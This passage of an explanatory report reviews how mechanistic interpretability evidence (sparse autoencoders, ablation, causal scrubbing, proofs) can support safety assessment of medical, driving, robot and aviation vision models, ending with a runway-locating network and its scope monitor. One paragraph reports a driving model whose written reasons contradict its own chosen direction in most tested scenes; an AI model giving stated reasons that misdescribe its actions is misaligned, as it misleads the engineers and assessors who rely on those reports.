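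- **Limits:** the account does not cover how the network computes red and octagon from pixels, or what else might activate them.

The account leads to predictions that an engineer can check. A red octagon on an advertising poster should cause a false report. If the features can take values between 0 and 1, the detector should miss a sign so faded that red falls to 0.5 or below, because 2 × 0.5 + 3 − 4 = 0. It should also miss a red sign if snow lowers octagon to two thirds or below. If the detector is required to recognize signs half covered in snow, the engineer has a specific reason to doubt that it can.

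Each method gives her a different document to put in the file:

| Method | Document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Dictionary of features with examples | Activity in one layer on the data used |
| Parameter decomposition | List of weight components and the inputs that need them | The weights, as far as the components add up to them |
| Weight-sparse training | Wiring diagram of a small circuit | One behaviour of a network trained for this purpose |
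| Ablation and patching | Table of effects | The chosen parts, inputs and measure |
| Attribution graph | Diagram of direct effects, with errors | One input |

### Medical imaging models

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, studied why MedGemma 4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, sometimes changes its answer when someone rephrases the question. They collected 158 clear cases with chest X-rays and used an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features on one of the model's 34 layers.

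One feature in particular tracked how formal the question was. Its activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" Formal wording made the model less likely to answer yes. When the researchers removed the change in this feature, they reversed an average of 44.8% of the shift between yes and no, and 23 of the 158 answers changed back.

They then switched the feature off for every question in a larger set. The rate of changed answers fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Switching off a random feature had no effect. This is a good example of the whole procedure of choosing a narrow behaviour, then finding, labelling and testing a part linked to it. But they also tried rewriting every question in one standard form, which requires no knowledge of the network. That reduced the rate to 12.4%, two thirds of the improvement from switching off the feature,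 and lowered accuracy by less.

Nakka's SAE on the mammography model also had 16,384 features. In several cases, keeping only about ten of them nearly restored the model's performance. For suspicious calcifications, seven of the ten leading features were strongly active inside the area that radiologists had marked. Another feature responded to the background and was active whether or not there was a calcification. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model relies partly on irrelevant cues. I think that goes too far, because a feature that is equally active in both groups does not help tell them apart. Ablating that feature would be a better test.

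An account of what a network part does can easily claim more than its evidence supports, as a study of chest X-rays shows. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for a part that reads the text hospitals print in the corner of an image. They found one attention head, among the 144 in a general image model, that focused on that corner instead of the lungs in 123 of 200 X-rays. When they painted over the text with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those images and hardly changed in the others.

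They then switched off the same head in a network trained to diagnose chest disease. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and in 5.2% of the rest. Switching off two more suspect heads at the same time also affected the corner-focused images no more than the others.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network also stores the shortcut elsewhere. It may, but the simpler explanation is that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the text. Painting over the text showed that it influences the head, but didn't show that the head influences the diagnosis. They also found the head in one network but switched it off in others that were trained differently. A manufacturer could honestly report that a head attends to printed text, but not that the diagnosis relies on a shortcut.

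### Driving models and robots

Gagvani and colleagues trained a planner on 250,000 samples of Waymo driving data. The planner's inputs are images from one front camera, the car's past motion and the intended route. Groups of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features matched the intended route with 98.3% accuracy, which is less impressive than it sounds because the planner is given the route.

The edited images are better evidence. In one example, adding a stop sign changed several features and shortened the planned path. The researchers then increased features one at a time to test whether those that responded to a stop sign, a red light or a pedestrian also made the car brake. The directions of the two effects matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so the strength of a feature's response to an edit explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect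 on braking. An assessor should not accept "this feature detects stop signs and makes the car brake" on that basis. The tests also used recorded drives, in which the car's actions don't affect later camera images.

Motzkus and Bernhard found a possible shortcut in a driving model called GTRS. Its "car ahead" features affected the output that predicts whether a path obeys traffic lights. They suspect the model learned this because a car close in front often means a junction or a red light. An engineer could test for this by showing the model a red light with no car in front.

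They also set three features to zero, which raised the model's overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. The original model, without an SAE, scored 0.524. Collision avoidance and lane keeping improved, but progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the car drove more cautiously. They chose the three features for their effect on the outputs and did not need to know what the features represent, so the intervention improved the model without explaining it.

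Grant and colleagues worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They recorded a model's internal activity during one task and injected it during another. One model, π0.5, followed the movements of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 trials, although the camera showed a different scene. This might be expected, since the injection overwrote so much of the activity behind the movement. In a more informative test on a real robot arm, they moved the block by 10 to 15 centimetres and injected the recorded activity, and the arm went to the block's old position in all 50 trials. The activity apparently encoded a place rather than an object. Injection had a much weaker effect in two other models, at 52.1% and 57.0%, so an account of one model may not apply to the next.

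Some driving models write out reasons for their actions. A manufacturer can't assume that this text describes the computation, though it looks like a much easier way to get an explanation. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), the model Alpamayo-1.5 contradicted its own stated direction, left or right, in 84 of 155 scenes.

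### How much researchers have explained

Researchers can extract features from models with billions of parameters, but have explained far less than they have extracted. The MedGemma study covers one feature in one layer and accounts for a little under half of one kind of error in selected cases. *Circuit Tracing* examines simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 SAEs on five models, ran over 420,000 trials and obtained 79 named concepts. Motzkus and Bernhard, whose chosen SAE had only 256 features, say that giving every feature a clear meaning is generally not feasible.

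If a person needed ten minutes to examine and label one feature (an invented figure), an SAE with 16,384 features would take about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. Labelling an SAE of that size for each of the 34 layers of a model like MedGemma 4B would take about 50 years, not counting the time to test the labels or work out how the features interact. Automatic labelling would shorten this, but somebody would still have to find the wrong labels.

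A manufacturer with a narrow question has much less work to do. At the same rate, an engineer could label the ten features that matter most for one mammography finding in under two hours and spend the rest of the week on ablations. She would learn what usually drives that output, but a feature outside the ten could still determine the output in a rare case.

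## Testing whether the account is true of the network

An engineer can use labels and ablations to build an account of her network, but an assessor still needs a reason to believe it. Several experiments show that an account can score well on the usual tests and still be misleading.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

An account can be faithful to what the network computes, complete (it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour) and minimal (it includes nothing unnecessary). The whole network is a faithful and complete account of itself, but nobody learns anything from that, so researchers look for a small circuit that is nearly as faithful and complete.

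To test a circuit, they replace the activity of everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. For a classifier they often measure the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one:

recovery = (margin with only the circuit − margin with everything replaced) / (margin of the full model − margin with everything replaced)

Suppose a full sign detector scores "stop" 4.0 higher than "yield". This margin falls to 3.6 when everything outside the circuit is replaced, and to 0 when everything is replaced. The circuit recovers 3.6/4.0, or 90%, of the margin. Barez and colleagues list a measure of this form under completeness, while other researchers call a similar one faithfulness, so an assessor should check the formula rather than rely on the name.

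Minimality also has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four degrees of it, using a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. The network combines the outputs of six parts by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Part 1 outputs x₂, parts 2 and 3 output x₁, parts 4 and 5 output x₁ XOR x₂, and part 6 always outputs 0. Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs x₂.

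- **Quasi-minimal:** the circuit contains at least one part it can't lose. Parts 1 to 5 qualify.
- **Locally minimal:** it can't lose any single part. Parts 1, 2 and 3 qualify, although removing 2 and 3 together does no harm.
- **Subset-minimal:** it can't lose any combination of parts. Parts 2 and 4 qualify.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no smaller circuit works. Part 1 qualifies.

An engineer who removes parts one at a time could therefore stop at a circuit three times larger than necessary. This is usually less of a safety problem than a missing part, because an unnecessary part mostly adds work.

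### What an average can hide

Two circuits, A and B, could each recover an average of 90% of the margin across 100 images of stop signs. Circuit A might recover 90% on every image, while circuit B recovers all of it on 90 images and none of it on the other ten.

Circuit A slightly understates the margin on every image but gives the right answer each time. The engineer learns nothing from Circuit B about ten images, which could be all the ones showing signs half covered in snow. A safety assessor cares most about cases like those, because the common ones are easy to test. She should ask for the recovery on each image and what the worst images have in common.

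Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a spread of this kind in one of the best-known circuits. The circuit, in the early language model GPT-2, completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben met, and Anna gave a book to" with the name that has appeared only once. Recovery varied by as much as 50 percentage points across the middle half of the sentences, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get that high when the full model's margin on a sentence is close to zero. These extremes can offset failures, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

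### A part that the tests never activate

Suppose training also gave the toy sign detector from the previous section a unit that activates only on billboards:

score = 2 × red + 3 × octagon + 5 × billboard − 4

An engineer who doesn't know about the billboard unit tests the old account on stop-sign images. The unit is at zero in all of them, so ablating it changes nothing. The full detector and the circuit of red and octagon both score +1, and the score with everything set to zero is −4. Recovery is (1 + 4)/(1 + 4), or 100%, on every image.

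Then the car passes a white billboard with no octagon on it. The detector scores 5 − 4 = +1 and reports a stop sign, whereas the account gives −4. Testing more stop-sign images would not have revealed the discrepancy. To find it, the engineer needs images without stop signs, or a list of the units she left out, with what activates each one and how much it can change the score.

Ablation can also miss a part that was active during the test. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the problem as overdetermination: when several causes would each have produced an effect, removing any one of them changes nothing. Imagine a detector that uses whichever is stronger, the octagon or the pole:

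score = 5 × max(octagon, pole) − 4

A normal sign on a pole scores +1, and it still does if the engineer ablates only the octagon or only the pole. She might report that the detector doesn't rely on the pole, but a bare pole would also score +1. To discover that reliance, she has to ablate both together or show the detector a pole with no sign.

### Scores that change with the ablation

The researchers who discovered the GPT-2 circuit reported a recovery of 87%. They had replaced the output of each part outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences, at particular word positions. Miller and his co-authors kept the circuit and varied the test:

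- Cutting individual connections instead of whole parts gave much higher scores. With specific word positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Copying in activity from another sentence generally gave lower scores than using an average.
- Ablating at every word position lowered the scores.
- Taking the percentage for each sentence before averaging gave higher scores than averaging the margins first.

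Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The connection-level test with specific positions arguably matched the original hypothesis most closely, so its score is especially problematic.

The value used to replace a part's output partly defines what the circuit has to do. An average keeps whatever is the same in all the sentences, such as the information that a name should come next, while zero removes that as well. If a sign detector is tested only on daylight images, an average likewise keeps the information that it is daytime.

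Hadad and colleagues found circuits in image networks in the usual way, by checking them on sampled images, and then used a formal verifier to check them on every possible image within a small distance of those samples. In a traffic-sign network, only 27.6% of these circuits stayed within the allowed error on all of those images. A second test let the activity outside the circuit vary over the range it could reach on nearby images. Of the circuits found by replacing that activity with zeros, 38.0% passed, as did 40.5% of those found by replacing it with averages.

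They also built the verifier into the search. All the resulting traffic-sign circuits passed and were barely larger, with about 30 image filters instead of 29. Finding one took about 17 minutes on average instead of a tenth of a second. The guarantee covers small changes in pixel values, so it wouldn't rule out an error caused by snow or a billboard.

### Several accounts that fit equally well

In the XOR example, part 1 alone reproduces the network perfectly. So do parts 2 and 4 together, although the two circuits share nothing.

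In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how often this happens in trained networks. One of their networks computed the XOR of two inputs with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough for them to test every circuit. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and, for each circuit, an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR. Together, these give more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

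The problem of multiple explanations got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so many different explanations can fit a network that computes it. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks, though the decline stopped being significant beyond four tasks. A street scene constrains an explanation far more than two binary inputs do, but engineers usually test a narrow behaviour on a narrow set of images, which loosens some of that constraint. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping in different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially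 different circuit.

An assessor needn't know which of two accounts is right if both imply the claim being assessed, such as that the detector ignores the pole. If they disagree about the claim, the engineer should look for an image on which they predict different results. An assessor should worry more about an engineer who stopped at the first account that fitted than about one who found two.

### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

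Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed. If the resulting dictionary listed the features the network really uses, changing the seed shouldn't change the dictionary much.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They matched each feature in one with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions). On the language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, autoencoders with about 33,000 features shared 42%. Even with nine seeds, around 35% of the features in a Pythia autoencoder appeared in none of the others. An older type of autoencoder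 learned more consistent features across seeds, and many unshared features still had a clear meaning.

The unshared features may matter less than you would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activity and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually, and often come from a small set of directions that each run divides up differently. An engineer might therefore reproduce the set of directions but not the individual features.

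Variation between seeds affects negative claims most. If an engineer finds a pole feature and ablation confirms its effect, the finding stands even if another seed would have missed it. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the network ignores poles, because another run might have found it.

The active features can also change when the input barely does. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. For a GPT-2 autoencoder, the overlap in the worst layer was equivalent to only eight or nine shared features. After a full rephrasing, it was about two. Other models and dictionaries kept more features, but all of them lost some. Some of the change may reflect a real difference in how the model processed the sentence, since its predicted next word changed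 for 21% of the single-word swaps. A comparable test for a sign detector would compare the active features for two photographs of the same sign taken a moment apart.

### Descriptions that fail under intervention

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis that needs its own tests.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. They sampled 300 descriptions from those that GPT-4's own scoring rated most highly. The neurons activated on 64% of the sentences the researchers wrote to fit the descriptions. The descriptions covered only half of the text that activated the neurons. The researchers then copied each neuron's activity from one input to another and found no evidence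 that the neurons carried the described concepts to the output.

The high ratings came from a test on five text samples that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Random text rarely contains "2001", so the test would rarely reveal the error. To test the description of a stop sign detector, an engineer would want near misses, such as red octagons that aren't signs and stop signs without poles.

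Features from sparse autoencoders do better than this, but not well enough to trust a description alone. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment on two small language models. Researchers selected features that were much more active before a particular word than the word's frequency would predict. They then ablated each feature on separate text and checked whether this harmed predictions of that word more than other predictions. It did for 45% of the features they could compare, and for 0.5% of equally active control features. The descriptions therefore contained real information, but more than half failed the test, some of which may have failed because the test was too insensitive to detect a small effect.

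Ranking features by the strength of the association doesn't solve this. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) finds that features with higher scores don't necessarily have larger effects under intervention.

### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard than recovery. The engineer writes her account as a small program and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. If she changes a variable in the program and makes the matching change in the network, both should give the same result.

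She can test this with interchange interventions, also called activation patching. She runs the original toy detector on four images: a stop sign, a red bus, a blue octagon and a blue car. She then copies the octagon value from each image into the run on each image, which gives 16 combinations. The detector reports a sign only in the four where the receiving image is red and the copied value comes from an octagon. The correct account predicts all 16 results.

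A wrong account, under which an octagon alone is enough, predicts a report in eight combinations, including the four in which the network does report a stop sign. It therefore agrees with the network in 12 of 16 cases. That score of 75% might look respectable, even though the account is wrong about every blue octagon. The account would have scored 100% if it had been tested only on images of stop signs.

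A perfect score doesn't guarantee a unique account either. In the small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate programs and found 159 perfect ways to match them to the neurons. They point out that the full theory of causal abstraction requires the engineer to account for every part of the network, but the usual score doesn't.

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests what an account leaves out. The engineer specifies which inputs should be interchangeable for each part, and replaces the part's activity with its activity on a random one of those inputs. For example, the red feature's value on a stop sign can come from a tomato if the feature tracks only redness, and the value of a unit that supposedly doesn't matter can come from any image. If the account is true, the behaviour should persist through all these replacements.

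This test would expose the billboard unit. Under the old account, the unit is irrelevant, so the engineer fills in its value from random images. If one image in ten contains a billboard, then in about one run in ten the red bus's score rises from −2 to +3 and the detector reports a sign. The test still depends on the images, and would not expose the unit if none of them contained a billboard.

Causal scrubbing takes a lot of computation because it treats each path through the network separately. With only two routes per layer, a network of 30 layers would have over a billion paths. Miller and his co-authors left such tests out of their experiments because the number of paths grows so fast.

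### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose workings they already know. The tool Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers can work out the correct circuit from the program. Miller and colleagues used two such networks to check three automatic methods for finding circuits.

In earlier work, the methods had failed to recover the full circuit. One disputed connection carried only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Setting it to zero destroys that information and breaks the network, while copying in its value from another input changes nothing. The earlier answer key was based on setting connections to zero, but the methods copied values from other inputs. Once the key and the methods used the same kind of ablation, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. So even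 when the program is known, which circuit counts as correct depends on the kind of ablation used.

In another kind of benchmark, researchers plant features in artificial data and check whether a sparse autoencoder finds them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can learn a direction that exactly matches a planted feature but never activate that direction when the feature is present. Only an intervention would reveal this failure.

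Barez and colleagues list larger benchmarks, mostly for language models:

- **MIB** has standard tasks for judging circuits and the variables researchers locate in a network.
- **RAVEL** uses interchange interventions to check whether a method has isolated a given concept.
- **SAEBench** combines reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders with practical tasks, such as removing gender bias.
- **AxBench** measures how well methods steer a model towards a chosen concept.

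Most of these measure how well an intervention works and do not compare an account with a complete known answer. A manufacturer can cite a good result to justify its choice of method, but it still has to test the account of its own network.

### Proofs built from an account

Testing covers only the inputs someone tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses mechanistic accounts of small networks to prove a minimum accuracy over every possible input.

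Their networks receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, calculated from the dimensions given. The researchers trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They found that the attention head concentrates on larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

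Running a network on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. An account allows a shorter proof, because the program that computes the guarantee can treat many inputs as one case. For anything the account doesn't explain, the program has to assume the worst possible value.

| Proof | Operations, roughly | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
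| Use the division into paths, check each path fully | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the account | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Use the most simplified account | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The 95.3% proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shorter proofs guarantee much less, and some almost nothing, even though the networks' accuracy is unchanged. For the same type of proof, more faithful accounts generally gave better bounds, so the bound can be used to grade an account. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to do this for both accuracy and simplicity.

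The bounds become loose because worst cases add up. Suppose ten parts of a sign detector each have an unexplained remainder that could change the score by up to 0.3. The remainders may mostly cancel in practice, but unless the proof shows that they must, it has to allow for a change of 3.0. A stop sign with a score of +1 would then count as a possible miss. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to larger proofs, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the remainders cancel.

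The guarantee is also an average over a precisely defined set of inputs. Nobody can define the set of all street scenes as precisely as the set of all choices of four numbers from 0 to 63. A bound of 95% also doesn't identify which inputs fall in the remaining 5%.

Other researchers prove narrower claims about larger models. For models of up to 3 billion parameters, *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) proves limits on how far a simplified copy of one block can differ from the original on a set of prompts, but doesn't establish what the block is for. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about attention from one input to a small neighbourhood around it. Ladner and Althoff retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder and cut the proven limit on its error by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a change of wording.

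*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) designs and modifies models so that a solver can check claims about their circuits or return a counterexample. The guarantee holds only in a domain that the engineers declare in advance.

### A checklist for an assessor

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets out eight requirements and finds that current methods fail two of them: locating circuits automatically at scale, and translating explanations into the terms of the domain with a measure of how much they cover. An assessor should therefore expect gaps, and can use these questions to narrow the manufacturer's claim to what the evidence supports:

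1. **Scope.** Which behaviour, inputs and version of the network does the account cover? Do the inputs include cases where the product should not respond, such as billboards?
2. **Method.** What did the engineers replace, with what values, and how did they calculate the score? Does it hold up under another reasonable choice?
3. **Worst cases.** On which inputs does the account recover least, and what do they have in common?
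4. **Omissions.** What did the engineers leave out, what activates it, and how far could it move the output?
5. **Backups.** Did they ablate suspected causes together as well as one at a time?
6. **Controls.** Did they compare the result with ablating random parts of the same size and similar activity?
7. **Descriptions.** Did they test each description on new inputs, including near misses, and by intervention?
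8. **Rivals.** Did they look for other accounts that fit, and test inputs on which the accounts disagree?
9. **Repetition.** Does the finding survive a new seed, a different sample of images and small changes to each image?
10. **Use.** Can someone who has only the account predict the network's output on new inputs better than someone without it?

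## A worked case: a network that locates runways

The closest test so far of whether an assessor could use such an explanation comes from aviation. In their guidance for aircraft, European regulators ask for explanations of how a learned component works, and in May 2026 a Stanford team tried to provide one for a network that finds runways in camera images.

### What the European guidance asks for

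The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. A Level 1 system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries out every action. A Level 2 system can also choose and carry out actions under the person's full oversight.

The paper covers learning assurance and explainability. Learning assurance means showing that engineers have found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the component will perform well on data it has not seen. On explainability, EASA says pilots need explanations that suit the task at hand, whereas engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators want "a very detailed level of transparency on the inner function" of the system. Neither the FDA's draft nor the UN vehicle rules call for that much transparency.

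The paper turns these ideas into numbered objectives. The following ones matter most for a runway network:

| Objective | Wording | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-02 | "characterise the need for explainability" | State what each group has to know; explanations should at least help to detect remaining bias and unintended behaviour |
| EXP-03 | "identify and document the methods" | Name the techniques that meet those needs, for the whole model or for single outputs |
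| EXP-05 | "monitor that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries" | Check in flight that conditions stay within the operational design domain (ODD) |
| LM-04 | "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" | Limit how much worse the network could perform in service than in development |
| LM-11 | "provide an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms" | Retrain with altered data or new random starting values, and compare |
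| HF-01 | "build its own individual situation representation" | Keep track of the aircraft, its surroundings and the pilot, as a basis for working with the pilot |

None of these objectives requires mechanistic interpretability. For EXP-03, EASA lists methods such as heat maps and collections of the images that most activate a part of the network. It also accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" and may then need an extra layer of protection against the remaining risk.

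One of the paper's examples is a runway finder, made by the company Daedalean, that shows landing guidance to general aviation pilots in clear daylight. Its developers used heat maps for EXP-03, and the paper concludes that the system can fully meet the explainability objectives. A manufacturer might therefore satisfy EASA with much less than an account of the network's parts.

The concept paper is not binding and is, in its own words, not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". The current edition, Issue 2, dates from 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). For aircraft, EASA will at first accept learned components only below the two highest assurance levels, which are for parts whose failure would be most serious.

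EASA has since begun rulemaking. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act, which applies to aircraft, as it does to cars, through the sector's own rules. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent, so they are unlikely to prescribe a particular way of explaining a network. The consultation ran for three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA still referred to the next edition of the concept paper as "Proposed Issue 03".

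### From an image to four corners

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, starts from a principle in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. The team also wanted evidence from inside the network.

The network finds the four corners of a runway in an image taken during the approach. Since the runway's real dimensions are known, a landing system can calculate the camera's position from those corners. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path.

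The network is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. It works in four steps:

1. It divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide.
2. It processes the patches together and produces 384 numbers for each one. These numbers are the patch's activity.
3. For each corner, the output layer multiplies a patch's activity by a set of weights and adds up the results, which gives the patch a score.
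4. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, then averages the positions of the patch centres using those shares.

In symbols, with *z* for a patch's activity, *c* for its centre and *w* for the weights for one corner:

corner position = Σ (share of patch p) × c_p, where the shares are softmax(w · z_p)

For example, suppose two neighbouring patches have centres 105 and 119 pixels from the left edge and receive shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The estimate is 0.75 × 105 + 0.25 × 119 = 108.5 pixels. The averaging lets the network locate a corner to within much less than the width of a patch.

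The output layer has only 1,536 weights (4 × 384). Valentin and colleagues kept it small so that it could not hide much computation, which means the information about the runway has to be in the patch activity. An assessor can confirm this from the design without interpretability research.

The images came from the LARDv2 dataset, which draws on a flight simulator (X-Plane), Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. The researchers cropped each image around the runway, assuming that another component would already have found it. About 64% of the images show airports with parallel runways, so the researchers painted a small coloured square in the top-left corner of those images to indicate which runway to locate. They left the square out of their analysis.

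### Content and style

The researchers then used a sparse dictionary to describe each patch's activity as a sum of at most 8 directions from a list of 512. Their method, K-SVD, limits the number of active directions instead of penalising their total strength. The reconstructions captured more than 90% of the variance in activity, but the robot experiments by Grant and colleagues showed that this does not guarantee they keep the information the output layer uses. Valentin and colleagues do not report how accurate the corner estimates are when computed from the reconstructions.

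To sort the directions, they compared the four image sources. All four show runways from the approach, but they differ in colours, textures and rendering. A direction that responds to the edge of a runway should therefore be active about equally often in each source, while one that responds to a simulator's artificial grass should be active mainly in one. The researchers measured the variation as

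CV = standard deviation of the four activation rates / their mean

Suppose one direction is active in 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% of patches from the four sources, and another is active in 37% of patches from one source and 1% from each of the others. Both have a mean of 10%, but the first has a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.07 and the second about 1.6. The researchers called directions with a CV below the median "contentful" and the rest "stylistic".

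The researchers looked at the patches that most activated some of the directions. The four content directions they show respond to features such as threshold markings, the tarmac's edges and the horizon, and the four style directions respond to textures and rendering faults. The labels look sensible, but the researchers describe the selection as slightly curated, and it covers only eight of the 512 directions.

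Finally, they estimated how much the output layer relies on each direction:

reliance = (strength of the output weights along the direction) × (average strength of the direction over all patches)

Content directions accounted for 81.7% of the total, averaged over five training runs. If this share measured what drives the corner estimates, an assessor would have some evidence that the network uses the runway rather than incidental features of the image.

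### Does the network rely on the runway?

The researchers also trained a second version of the network, which provides a useful check on that inference. The first version started from a network already trained on a large collection of general images, while the second started from random values.

| Average over five runs | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error on training images | 1.6 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
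| Median error on test images | 1.91 pixels | 3.19 pixels |
| Mean error on test images | 4.39 pixels | 7.45 pixels |
| Reliance on content | 81.7% | 79.8% |

Both versions fit the training images about equally well, but the pretrained one is much more accurate on new images. Their reliance figures are statistically indistinguishable, although a network that relies on irrelevant cues should do worse on new images. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that reliance on content can't explain the gap in accuracy. An assessor who saw only the reliance figures could not tell which network to prefer.

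The 81.7% also needs a baseline. That baseline may be above 50%, even though half the directions count as content, because a direction that is active in all four sources will tend to be active more often overall. Suppose a content direction is active in 10% of patches from every source, and a style direction is active in 10% of patches from one source and never in the others. If the sources are the same size, the style direction is active in only 2.5% of all patches. If both directions also have the same strength when active and the same output weight, content would still receive 10/12.5, or 80%, of the reliance. The actual rates may be less lopsided than in this example. The researchers could estimate the baseline by repeating the calculation with random output weights.

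The labels are relative, because splitting at the median makes half the directions count as content in any network, even one in which every direction responds mainly to a single source. A direction can also be common to all four sources but unrelated to the runway. The researchers give clear skies as an example of a shared property that their method would misclassify. A direction that responds to the service road beside a runway would also count as content if such roads appear in all the sources, and the network could then fail at an airport without one.

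This is more serious because the images come from simulators and satellites, not from cameras on aircraft. Glare on a lens or rain on a windscreen might affect the network in ways that tests on these images would miss. EASA says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate.

Most importantly, the researchers did not ablate any direction. Their reliance score can count activity that has no effect on the answer. For example, if a direction for haze is equally strong in every patch of an image, it raises all the patch scores by the same amount, so the shares and the corner estimates stay the same.

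Ablation would take little compute in this network. An engineer could subtract all the style directions from the patch activity, run the small output layer again and measure how far the corners move. If they hardly moved, the claim would be much stronger. She would still not know how the earlier layers compute the content directions, which might themselves depend on a shortcut.

### A monitor for missing runways

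The researchers also built a monitor to warn when the network has not found enough of the runway to support a prediction. They call such an image "out of model scope". To check an image, the monitor combines the patch activity using the output layer's own shares, decomposes the result into at most 8 directions, and records which ones are active. It then calculates

probability that the image is in scope = σ(b + Σ β_j a_j)

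Here *a* is 1 for an active direction and 0 for an inactive one, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers did not allow *b* to be positive or any weight β to be negative. The monitor therefore treats an image as out of scope by default, and active directions can only raise the probability that it is in scope. With invented values of −2 for *b* and 1.5 for each weight, an image with no active directions would get a probability of 12%, and one with three would get 92%.

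Training selected an average of 34 of the 512 directions, and 78% of those were content directions, compared with the 50% expected from a random selection. The researchers tested the monitor on images with the runway in the frame and on crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. It had an AUROC of 0.96, which means that given one random image of each kind, it ranks the one with the runway higher about 96% of the time.

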